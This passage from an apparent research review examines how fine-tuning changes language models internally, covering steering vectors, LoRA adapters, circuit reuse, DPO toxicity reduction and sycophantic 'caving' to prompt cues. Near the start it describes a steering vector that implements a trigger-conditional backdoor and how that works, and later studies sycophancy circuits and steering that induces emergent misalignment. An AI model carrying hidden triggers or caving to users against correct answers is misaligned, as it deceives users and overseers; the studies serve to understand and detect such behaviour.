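The researchers trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLPs. On the three tasks other than the backdoor task, an adapter in one well-chosen layer did at least as well as adapters in every layer. For each of these three tasks, they recorded the vectors that the one-layer adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter in effect used only one of the 64 directions its rank allowed.

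This measurement ignores the length of the vectors, and the researchers also dropped the sign, so it shows that the vectors lie along a single direction but not that the shift is constant. They then combined the adapter's vectors into one fixed vector and added it to the original model. On the functions task, this fixed vector matched the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. The adapter probably worked much like a constant vector there, but with some dependence on the input that the fixed vector lost.

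Vectors trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better on the same three tasks. But for the locations and functions tasks, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the codename, so training did not have to determine when the vector should apply.

The backdoor result is more surprising. A fixed vector, added at the last token of every prompt, gave almost perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same type as the training data, even though acting one way with the trigger and another without it seems to require a conditional mechanism. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that they match the trigger's keys. The model then takes in information from the trigger that favours the risky option, and without a trigger there is nothing to match. The backdoor stopped working when the researchers restored the original queries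 in every layer, though they describe this evidence as preliminary. Neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report its backdoor reliably, so the result shows conditional behaviour but not successful out-of-context reasoning.

### Reasoning from biases and rank-1 adapters

If one vector can do this much, a vector in every layer might reproduce much of the effect of reasoning training. An earlier paper, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), compared such vectors with full training and rank-4 LoRA, using the same reinforcement learning method for all three. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training and testing on MATH, a set of competition problems.

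| Starting model | Before training | Full training | One vector per layer | Rank-4 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The vectors recovered between 80% and 116% of the gain from full training here, and between 88% and 100% when the researchers trained and tested on GSM8K. A figure above 100% means that the vectors produced a larger gain than full training, so full training is not an upper limit. The largest shortfall was for Llama-3.1-8B trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, which scored 45.2% with vectors, 52.1% with full training and 52.5% with LoRA. LoRA often closed the gaps that the vectors left, though not for the same model on MATH.

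Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the model already has. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features, which the experiment does not test. The reward required the correct answer to appear in a box, and starting scores of about 1% suggest that some models rarely met that requirement. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning the format.

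Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, show why a low-rank change should not be confused with a constant shift. They added a rank-1 adapter to every attention and MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on the AIME 2024 maths competition, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

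Each of the 448 adapters adds its direction in an amount that depends on the token. One responded consistently to the word "Wait" and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. The adapters with the most influence on the output were in layers 44 to 46 and layer 62 of 64, so not all of them were next to the output matrix. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model with these directions, but the results were inconclusive. They saw an effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and at that strength the model was very prone to stop and backtrack.

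"Steering" can also refer to a change that depends on the input. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) changed activations after each block and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Their definition lets the change be a function of the activation, so this result is not evidence that a constant shift would be enough.

### Whether the original fine-tune used a vector

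A fixed vector can make the starting model behave exactly like the fine-tuned one without matching the change fine-tuning made. In the functions task, Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function from different random seeds. These vectors pointed in quite different directions, so at most one of them could match the change a given adapter had made.

The clearest evidence of the difference comes from image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied six image models that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning. They fitted constant vectors that made each starting model imitate the output of its tuned version, and these recovered 90% to 96% of the gain in reward. Adding the average change that training had made to the activations recovered only 12% to 79%. For the model tuned to draw legible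 text, the average recovered 22% and the fitted vectors 94%. The part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the average kept 96% of their gain.

The paper's title therefore claims more than these results establish. Some other evidence does favour a shared mechanism. In both the steered and the tuned models, most of the gain disappeared when the researchers restored what the image tokens read from the prompt's text tokens. But fitted vectors can also imitate changes unrelated to steering. They removed 33% to 44% of the error even when the target was a model with random adapter weights, compared with 69% to 87% for the models tuned by reinforcement learning. The vectors also did less well after supervised fine-tuning that taught a model to draw a new subject, where a LoRA of the same size recovered more.

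An effective steering vector can also be far larger than any change the model makes by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested two language models and found that their steering vectors were 77 and 26 times the size of the natural change in activations. Steering at the natural size had little effect.

To find out whether a fine-tune used a constant shift, an investigator can run the starting and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. If d is the difference at one token, a useful measure is

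C = ‖mean of d‖² / mean of ‖d‖²

C is 1 if the difference is the same on every token. It is 0.8 if the difference is v on half the tokens and 3v on the rest, and 0 if it is v on half and −v on the rest. The absolute cosine similarity is 1 in all three cases, so it cannot replace C. The text should include prompts unlike the training data, because a shift that appears only on training prompts is conditional.

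The investigator should also give the old and new versions of each layer the same input before comparing their outputs. Otherwise, a constant shift in an early layer may look input-dependent in a later one. Meral and colleagues made this comparison for two of the image models. Adding only the average of each layer's change closed 62.5% of the squared gap between the starting and tuned models' outputs for the model tuned to human preferences, but only 31% for the one tuned to draw text.

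A high C shows that the change is nearly constant, but not that the constant part causes the behaviour. To test that, an investigator can add the average difference to the starting model and subtract it from the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tune relies on a constant shift, the behaviour should appear in the starting model and mostly disappear from the fine-tuned one. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) built its vectors from this kind of average to reproduce the broad misbehaviour that some models show after narrow training.

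Averaging can lose a lot when the change depends on the input. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) converted LoRA adapters into vectors by calculating how a small increase in an adapter's strength would change the activations, then averaging over prompts. They did this for three writing styles in three small models. The original adapters produced the intended styles 78% of the time, and the vectors 43%. Some of this gap may instead be because the adapters acted in every layer and each vector in only one.

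By this standard, Wang and colleagues have good evidence that the one-layer adapters they examined use a constant shift. They measured what the adapter itself added, included unrelated text and tried the extracted vector in the original model. Their evidence does not establish that adapters in every layer, or full fine-tuning, would use a constant shift for the same tasks.

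## Existing features used more strongly or in new situations

Fine-tuning reuses a feature or circuit when the starting model already has it and training changes only its strength, its inputs or the conditions that trigger it. Of the imaginary refusal models described earlier, model B uses an existing feature more strongly, and model C puts one to a new use.

When fine-tuning makes a model reuse an existing feature, the model can appear to have learned a new one. Before training, Model B already represents harmfulness, but too weakly to make it refuse, so the representation doesn't show in its replies. Someone who saw it start to refuse after training might conclude that it had just learned to recognise harm.

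To show reuse in a real model, researchers need evidence that the feature or circuit exists in the starting model and that the fine-tuned model's new behaviour depends on it. Finding it in both models is not enough, because it could remain after fine-tuning without contributing to the new behaviour.

### Entity tracking and cross-model activation patching

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about the things a text mentions. Each prompt places seven objects in seven lettered boxes and asks what one box contains. Llama-7B, an open-weight model, answered 66% of these prompts correctly. Two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic, which has no obvious connection to entity tracking, scored 82%.

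The researchers first looked for the circuit in Llama-7B. They replaced the signal passing from one attention head to another with the signal from a prompt with random boxes and objects, and kept the heads where this most lowered the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 heads remained, in four groups. One group gathers information around the earlier mention of the box, and another finds the right object's position in the list. A third carries that position to the last token, where the fourth uses it to find the object and copy its name.

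They then tested the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average and leaving the MLP layers intact. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Whole model | 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

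Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less, so the original circuit clearly still works after fine-tuning. But it explains only 6 or 7 points of the 16-point improvement, since the 72 heads score 66% in Llama-7B and 72% or 73% in the arithmetic models. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original one. The extra heads did the same jobs as the original heads.

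To find out which step had improved, the researchers introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching moves activations between two prompts in one model, whereas this method moves them between two models on the same prompt:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and record the outputs of the chosen heads.
2. Run the starting model on the same prompt, replacing the outputs of the same heads with the recorded ones.
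3. Let the rest of the starting model finish the computation with its own weights, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this over many prompts and calculate the accuracy.

A natural measure of the result is the share of the improvement that the patch recovers:

R = (A_patched − A_start) / (A_tuned − A_start)

where A is accuracy. With a starting model at 66% and a tuned model at 82%, a patched accuracy of 74% would give an R of 0.5. Patching the heads that copy the object's name raised Llama-7B to the full level of the arithmetic models, an R of about 1. Patching the heads that carry its position also gave a large improvement.

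The method works only if both models represent the same information in similar ways. Fine-tuning evidently changed Llama's representations little enough for the method to work, but there is no reason to expect two models trained separately to be compatible.

A high R also doesn't show which weights changed, because the copying heads come last in the circuit and their outputs already include any improvement in the earlier steps. The gain from patching the position heads suggests that some of the improvement came from those earlier steps.

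Other studies emphasize how circuits change. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) describes fine-tuning as forming a new circuit, because many connections between components entered or left the circuit, mostly in the middle layers. That study kept only connections above the 95th percentile of importance, so a small change in score could add or remove one. Chen, Chen and Yang (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits throughout supervised fine-tuning and found that they kept changing. A description of the starting model's circuit can therefore be inaccurate by the end of training, even if most of the circuit's heads remain.

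### DPO and toxicity

An early study of preference training also found that old mechanisms remain after training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT2-medium, a small language model, less toxic. They trained it on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies.

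Before DPO training, Lee and colleagues identified 128 MLP neurons that push the model towards toxic words when active. DPO left the weights of these neurons almost unchanged. Small changes spread over many earlier neurons shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate the 128 neurons. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they were able to restore the toxicity. They contrast this with controlled experiments by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning added a small "wrapper" in the late layers.

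The later paper *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, showed that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons in each starting model to their average activations after DPO, a form of cross-model patching, produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT2-medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

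Most of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity, and the rest changed in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether a neuron writes towards or against toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups gave between 85% and 121% of DPO's reduction. The figure could exceed 100% because the patch left out the neurons that worked against the reduction.

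The correction still supports the view that DPO reuses existing features, since each neuron's output direction was almost the same before and after DPO. But it means DPO slightly adjusted a very large number of neurons, so a researcher who examined only the obviously toxic ones would miss most of the change.

### A shared circuit for following cues

*Many Biases, One Circuit* follows one behaviour through several stages of training. Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, which the researchers call caving. They tested four kinds of cue on multiple-choice questions: an answer suggested by the user, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example that answers the same question incorrectly.

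To find the heads responsible, they reset each head's output at the last token to its value on the same prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many answers this restored, then reset the top eight together on held-out cases of caving. This reversed between 69% and 92% of the cases in chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test cases had also been used to choose the heads. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread across more heads, and resetting eight reversed only 44% of cases.

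The four kinds of cue seem to share a circuit. In two models, the researchers chose heads using three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth, and the heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the cases.

Caving seems to depend more on what these heads receive from earlier layers than on any change to their own weights. The researchers copied query and output weights from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B into six of the heads in Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a chat model built from it. If fine-tuning had produced cue-following by changing those weights, this should have reduced caving, but the rate went from 80% to between 81% and 82%. When they copied the chat model's first twelve layers into the pretrained model, caving in chat format rose from 21% to 90%.

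The Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 developers published checkpoints after each stage of training, so the researchers could also study the final step, from DPO to reinforcement learning. They measured how much a cue raised the probability of the option it pointed to. This effect was larger after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons, and the change was statistically significant in 11 of them.

They then ran the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints on the same prompts and swapped their attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, in six middle layers. Each model used its own weights for everything else. If S is the cue's effect, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

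M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own)

M was between 0.61 and 0.73 for suggested answers in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whichever checkpoint received the swap. But the difference it helps to explain is small. On a broader set of questions with suggested answers, the final stage raised the cue's effect by only about 7 percentage points in each model.

The researchers set rules for many of their tests in advance, and they list 13 that the results did not meet. The most serious failure was in testing whether the six layers are special, which required them to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. In Tulu, two random sets moved 63% and 74%, but both included layer 17, which contains one of the circuit's main heads. New random sets that avoided all the circuit's layers moved less than 30% in all 80 tests. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated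 in the circuit's part of the network, but the researchers noticed layer 17's role only after seeing the first results, and they reused the same questions.

Other failures limit how precisely the circuit explains the change. When the researchers adjusted attention to the cue only in the three heads that most often attend to the suggested option's letter, the effect moved by 36% to 37% in OLMo and not at all in Tulu, so these heads cannot fully explain the final stage.

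The results are also much weaker outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions, Gemma-2-2b abandoned 154 of 218 correct answers when the user stated a wrong belief. Resetting the circuit's heads restored 15.6% of them, while resetting random heads restored up to 7.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, resetting the circuit's heads restored 4 of 56, one more than the best set of random heads. Some of the circuit's heads may simply help models choose between lettered options. The study supports a shared circuit for cues in multiple-choice tests, but only a modest role for it in sycophancy in general.

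### How chat format makes old behaviour look new

The same study shows that a tester could easily mistake the activation of this circuit for new learning. In chat format, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B rarely followed cues. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue. On 400 prompts where Meta's own chat version of the model gave in to the cue, the fine-tuned model chose the suggested option 86% to 94% of the time. Tulu's supervised model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time.

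The same eight heads from Llama's chat version accounted for 54% to 73% of the new model's caving, though these replies alone might suggest that fine-tuning had taught the model to defer to users. Even training on 200 examples of code raised caving to about the same level as the full supervised training did.

The lightly tuned models were less accurate, which weakens the comparison. Without a cue, they answered 48% to 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for Tulu's supervised model, so some of their caving may be guessing. However, the cue's effect on them also matched its effect on the supervised model on a separate set of questions, which the researchers chose without looking at any model's answers.

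Prompting alone had part of the same effect. Eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the pretrained model's caving from 22% to 69%. The dialogue had to be in chat format. The researchers tested both formats on 41 items, made from 11 questions with different cues. The model answered all of these items correctly without the cue. It caved on 19 of them after the chat turns, but on none after the same text without chat roles. Adding a single vector at one early layer also made the pretrained model cave about as often as the supervised one. A constant shift, the kind of change described in the previous section, can therefore switch on a much more complicated existing circuit.

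Researchers can make the mistake even with access to activations. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and chat versions of five models on identical prompts. Four of the pretrained models gave in to the cues on only 0.2% to 4% as many questions as their chat versions did. These pretrained models' activations also contained much less information about which cues would succeed. Gupta and colleagues concluded that chat training was largely responsible for the bias.

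Their later paper, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, suggests that the prompt format caused much of this difference. A model counts as caving only if it first answers correctly without the cue, and in chat format four of six pretrained models answered just 11% to 16% of questions correctly. In plain text, which both versions can read, pretrained models caved often. The table gives caving rates (%) on questions that both versions answered correctly without a cue.

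| Model | Chat format: pretrained | Chat format: chat version | Plain text: pretrained | Plain text: chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0 | 62 | 70 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 2 | 37 | 71 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 48 | 75 | 58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46 | 14 | 51 | 19 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20 | 15 | 25 | 8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19 | 77 | 33 | 43 |

In chat format, training appears to create caving in both Gemma models and Llama. In plain text, it significantly reduces caving in Llama and the larger Gemma, and makes no clear difference in the smaller Gemma. Only OLMo-2 caves more after training in both formats, but that increase in plain text was not significant when the researchers scored the generated text.

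A customer of a fine-tuning service can infer that an ability probably existed before tuning if the behaviour appears after training on data that contain no examples of it, or if different prompts bring it out in the starting model. Neither result shows that the tuned model uses the same circuit as the starting model. If no prompt brings out the behaviour, the customer may not have found the right format. Customers also usually start from a chat model, so they cannot compare it with the pretrained version.

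### A direction measured before training

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) studies what a model does when the prompt contradicts a fact it has memorised. Gupta and Gupta looked for a mechanism behind this behaviour before fine-tuning, then tested whether the trained models depended on it. They trained nine versions of the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. On the kind of questions used for DPO training, DPO raised the rate at which the model followed the prompt from 59% to 96%. Supervised training on conflicting facts helped moderately, and reinforcement learning helped little.

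In every version examined, at least seven of the eight attention heads that mattered most to the choice, out of 336, were the same as in the starting model. The heads that mattered most in a test of memory recall were all different. But the reinforcement learning versions kept all eight heads and had barely improved. The overlap therefore shows that the old heads remained important, but it doesn't explain why DPO worked so much better.

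The stronger evidence comes from a direction in the residual stream that the researchers calculated from the starting model alone. They averaged its activations when it followed the prompt and subtracted the average when it answered from memory. They then subtracted this direction from the trained models' activations. On a separate test, the share of questions on which the DPO model followed the prompt fell to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. For the model trained on conflicting facts, the share fell to 26.7%, compared with 67.2% for the random direction.

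Subtracting the direction shows that the trained models needed it, but doesn't separate what training added from what was already there. Afterward, the supervised model followed the prompt much less often than the starting model, which did so about 46% of the time, so the subtraction must also have removed some of its original ability. The DPO model also gave neither answer more often than before. Adding the direction to the starting model is more informative, and recovered 35% of DPO's gain at a strength that passed the researchers' checks for side effects. Gupta and Gupta therefore have good evidence that DPO relies on an existing feature, but most of the gain needed something more than a fixed increase in it.

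### Whether reasoning training teaches new abilities

Reasoning models often backtrack, stopping partway through a solution to write "Wait" and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, traced part of this behavior to a direction already present in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model that does not backtrack. They gave the pretrained model text written by a reasoning model and recorded its activations shortly before each change of approach. Adding a vector built from these activations made the reasoning model backtrack more, but did not make the pretrained model do so.

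The fine-tuned model therefore responds in a new way to a feature that existed before fine-tuning. This counts as reuse if the term refers to the feature alone, but not if it covers the whole path from feature to behaviour. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. The direction was often active when that model did not backtrack, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested the broader claim that pretrained models can already carry out the individual steps of reasoning, and that further training teaches them when to use each one. They used a reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its work into a few categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the pretrained model towards that kind of step.

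They then built a hybrid of the two models. If both predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which category is needed, the hybrid adds the corresponding vector to the pretrained model, and the pretrained model chooses the token. The researchers compared the hybrid's accuracy with that of the two original models on three sets of maths problems.

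The hybrid recovered an average of 76% of the improvement for four models trained by reinforcement learning, while adding vectors at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11%, though their results for all three tests average about 8%. The clearest comparison is between three reasoning models built from the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and MATH500.

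| Reasoning model | Training | Test | Pretrained | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| | | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| | | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 | 29% |
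| | | MATH500 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

The hybrid's performance depended on the vectors. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, replacing them with random vectors made the hybrid worse than the pretrained model, and choosing categories at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

But the 76% average overstates the case for larger models and harder problems. The two largest models trained by reinforcement learning recovered only 49% to 60% on the two harder tests. The smallest recovered 95% and 107% on those tests, but its reasoning training had improved its scores there by less than 10 points. The hybrid also uses the reasoning model at every token, so its results don't show that the pretrained model could reason this well alone. And because the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's choices, a vector that works may not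 match a feature the pretrained model uses by itself. The fitted steering vectors in the previous section had the same problem.

The low recovery for imitation-trained models is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues argue that imitating a teacher gives a model new reasoning mechanisms. They find that recovery improves with model size, perhaps because larger pretrained models already have more of the teacher's methods. They also accept that their vectors may be bad at capturing what these models learned, so failing to reproduce a gain with one vector per category is only weak evidence that training created new mechanisms.

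## New circuits, and when a circuit counts as new

Fine-tuning doesn't add layers or heads, so a "new circuit" has to be made from parts the starting model already had. The term could mean any of three things:

- Components take part in a behaviour that they did not contribute to before.
- Components that already took part pass information to each other along new connections.
- The model performs a function that the starting model could not perform under any prompt.

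Whether a component or connection is new is a matter of degree. Every block in a transformer can read what the earlier blocks wrote to the residual stream, so any two blocks are already weakly connected. A researcher has to decide how strong a connection must be to count as new.

Requiring a new function avoids this problem. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses a version of this standard, calling training elicitation if it only makes a model's accessible behaviours more reliable, and creation if it lets the model do what it previously could not. But this distinction is about outputs, so the imaginary models B and D are classified the same way because they refuse the same prompts, although only D has an extra component.

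The three standards can also give different results for the same model. Suppose some of a model's heads and MLPs subtract one number in the prompt from another, and others multiply two numbers in the prompt. The model can't answer (61 − 45) × 45 directly, because the multiplying components can only take numbers from the text. After fine-tuning, they can also take the result of the subtraction, 16, and the model answers 720. The model has a new connection but no new components. Whether it has a new function depends on whether the starting model may write down "16" before it answers. If it may, the multiplying components can read that number from the text, so the model could already solve the problem and the function isn't new.

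### Wrappers in models with known abilities

It is usually hard to tell what a model could already do before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by building small models whose abilities they controlled. The work is old and the models are tiny, but few later studies have varied the starting ability so directly.

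They define a capability as a function f that a simple linear readout can recover from some layer of the model, for every input in a stated range. A model can therefore have a capability that doesn't show in its answers. Fine-tuning may teach the model a further step g, so that the model computes g(f(x)). They call g a wrapper if it sits in a few components and g(f(x)) is the right answer on the training data but not on the task in general.

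Their main task was counting letters. The starting model could count the a's in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count the b's. In some training sets, the number of b's was always the number of a's plus a constant, which gave the model a shortcut. If the constant is 1, the model can count the a's and add 1. On a string with seven a's and twelve b's, this wrapper gives 8 instead of 12.

One set of experiments used Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into transformer weights. The program only counted a's, so the model could not count b's. At a learning rate of 0.01, fine-tuning without the shortcut raised its accuracy on b's to 98.8%, and it now attended to the b's as well as the a's. When every training example contained the shortcut, the model scored 98.3% on strings with the shortcut and 0.2% on strings without it, and it paid almost no attention to the b's. Deleting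 a single weight from a model trained with the shortcut could raise its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 points. The training data therefore determined whether the model learned to attend to a new letter or to wrap its old count.

The researchers also trained models of about 3 million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar. They varied how often the counting questions in pretraining were about b, then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on counting b's. The table gives accuracy (%) at counting b's in strings without the shortcut.

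| Pretraining questions about b | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Learning rate | No shortcut in training | Shortcut in 80% of examples | Shortcut in all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 99.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 27.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 99.8 | 85.7 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 27.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 51.8 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 30% | 99.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 99.9 | 16.0 |
| 30% | 99.9 | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 100 | 19.6 |
| 30% | 99.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 99.8 | 99.9 | 73.9 |

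Every model in the last column scored at least 99.9% on strings that contained the shortcut, so a tester whose strings resembled the training data would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

A model that could already count b's kept doing so as long as the shortcut failed on some training examples. When the shortcut always worked, the model mostly stopped counting b's at the two higher learning rates. The model that started with a weak ability to count b's learned to do so properly only if the shortcut sometimes failed and the learning rate was high enough.

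Jain and colleagues looked for wrappers in three ways:

- **Pruning:** They deleted the neurons whose removal should most reduce the loss on the old task. In models with a weak ability to count b's, fine-tuned at a small learning rate on data with the shortcut, deleting 5 to 15 neurons largely restored counting of a's and reduced accuracy on the new task. Deleting neurons is very unlikely to build a counter, so the old one must have survived.
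- **Probing:** They trained a linear readout on the output of each layer to predict the number of a's. It usually worked about as well as in the starting model, even when the fine-tuned model no longer gave that number as its answer. It did worse after fine-tuning at the higher of the two learning rates they probed, in models with a weak ability to count b's.
- **Reverse fine-tuning:** They trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again. Models that had started with a strong ability to count b's needed 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weak one about 3,000. A comparison model, which had first learned to count b's and then had to learn a's, needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate.

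The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is fairly small, so for the weak models the pruning result is better evidence than the relearning speed.

They repeated the relearning test on 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories, after fine-tuning them to avoid plot twists. After one fine-tuning method, 12% of stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining, which makes this the fairest comparison. Thirty steps of retraining raised the share to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used earlier, and the control's share to 31%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up on this measure, though its loss on stories with twists stayed higher.

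The paper's table supports a narrower claim than its conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and no shortcut, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy at counting b's from 27.1% to 99.8%, so the model gained an ability it had mostly lacked. The experiments don't show whether it built a second counter or extended the existing one to another letter, which would be a new connection to an old component. Very high learning rates could also destroy the old ability. Gentle retraining could not restore the compiled model's ability to count a's after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1.

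### Arithmetic that the starting model did badly

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* looks for new circuits in ordinary language models. The study uses five kinds of maths problem that the models initially did badly on: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. For problems in the range up to 300, fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA raised Pythia-1.4B's scores on the five tasks from between 15.7% and 39.8% to between 80.5% and 98.6%.

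They searched for a circuit in the starting model and at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. For each problem they made a corrupted copy, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus, and compared the value e that each connection carried in the two versions. The score of a connection is roughly

|(e_corrupted − e_clean) · g|

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that value, averaged over five points between the clean and corrupted versions. The score estimates how much the output would change if only this connection carried the corrupted value. The researchers kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit.

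They then measured how many components and connections entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, as a share of the number in the first circuit. Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components, and both rates slowed as accuracy improved. The pattern was the same with full fine-tuning, with two other methods that train few weights, and in two larger models.

The researchers describe the result as a new circuit, but part of the difference comes from how they counted. If training replaces ten of a head's 20 connections in the circuit, ten connections have left and ten have joined, yet the head counts as unchanged. A connection near the cut-off also adds to the rate each time it leaves or returns. A useful baseline would be the number of connections that change when the search runs twice on the same model with different problems.

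The circuits found before training are also hard to interpret. The researchers checked that each circuit reproduced its own model's output, and most scored above 80%. But a circuit can score well by reproducing wrong answers, so if a model gets 18% of its sums right, its circuit may mainly produce a plausible number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a related problem with the same search method, applied to checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B. Accuracy on several tasks stayed near chance for most of pretraining, so removing a circuit could do little measurable damage, and the test could not show whether the model needed it.

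There is better evidence that the changed connections matter. When the researchers gave larger adapters to the five layers where connections had changed most, accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave them to five random layers.

They also tested problems like (61 − 45) × 45. Pythia-1.4B solved 0.9% of these before fine-tuning and 64.7% after fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA. Of the 1,000 strongest connections in the circuit for these problems, 470 were also among the 1,000 strongest in the combined circuits for the two separate operations. That suggests some reuse, but the circuits for the two operations shared 357 of their top 1,000 connections with each other, so much of the overlap may be connections used for arithmetic in general.

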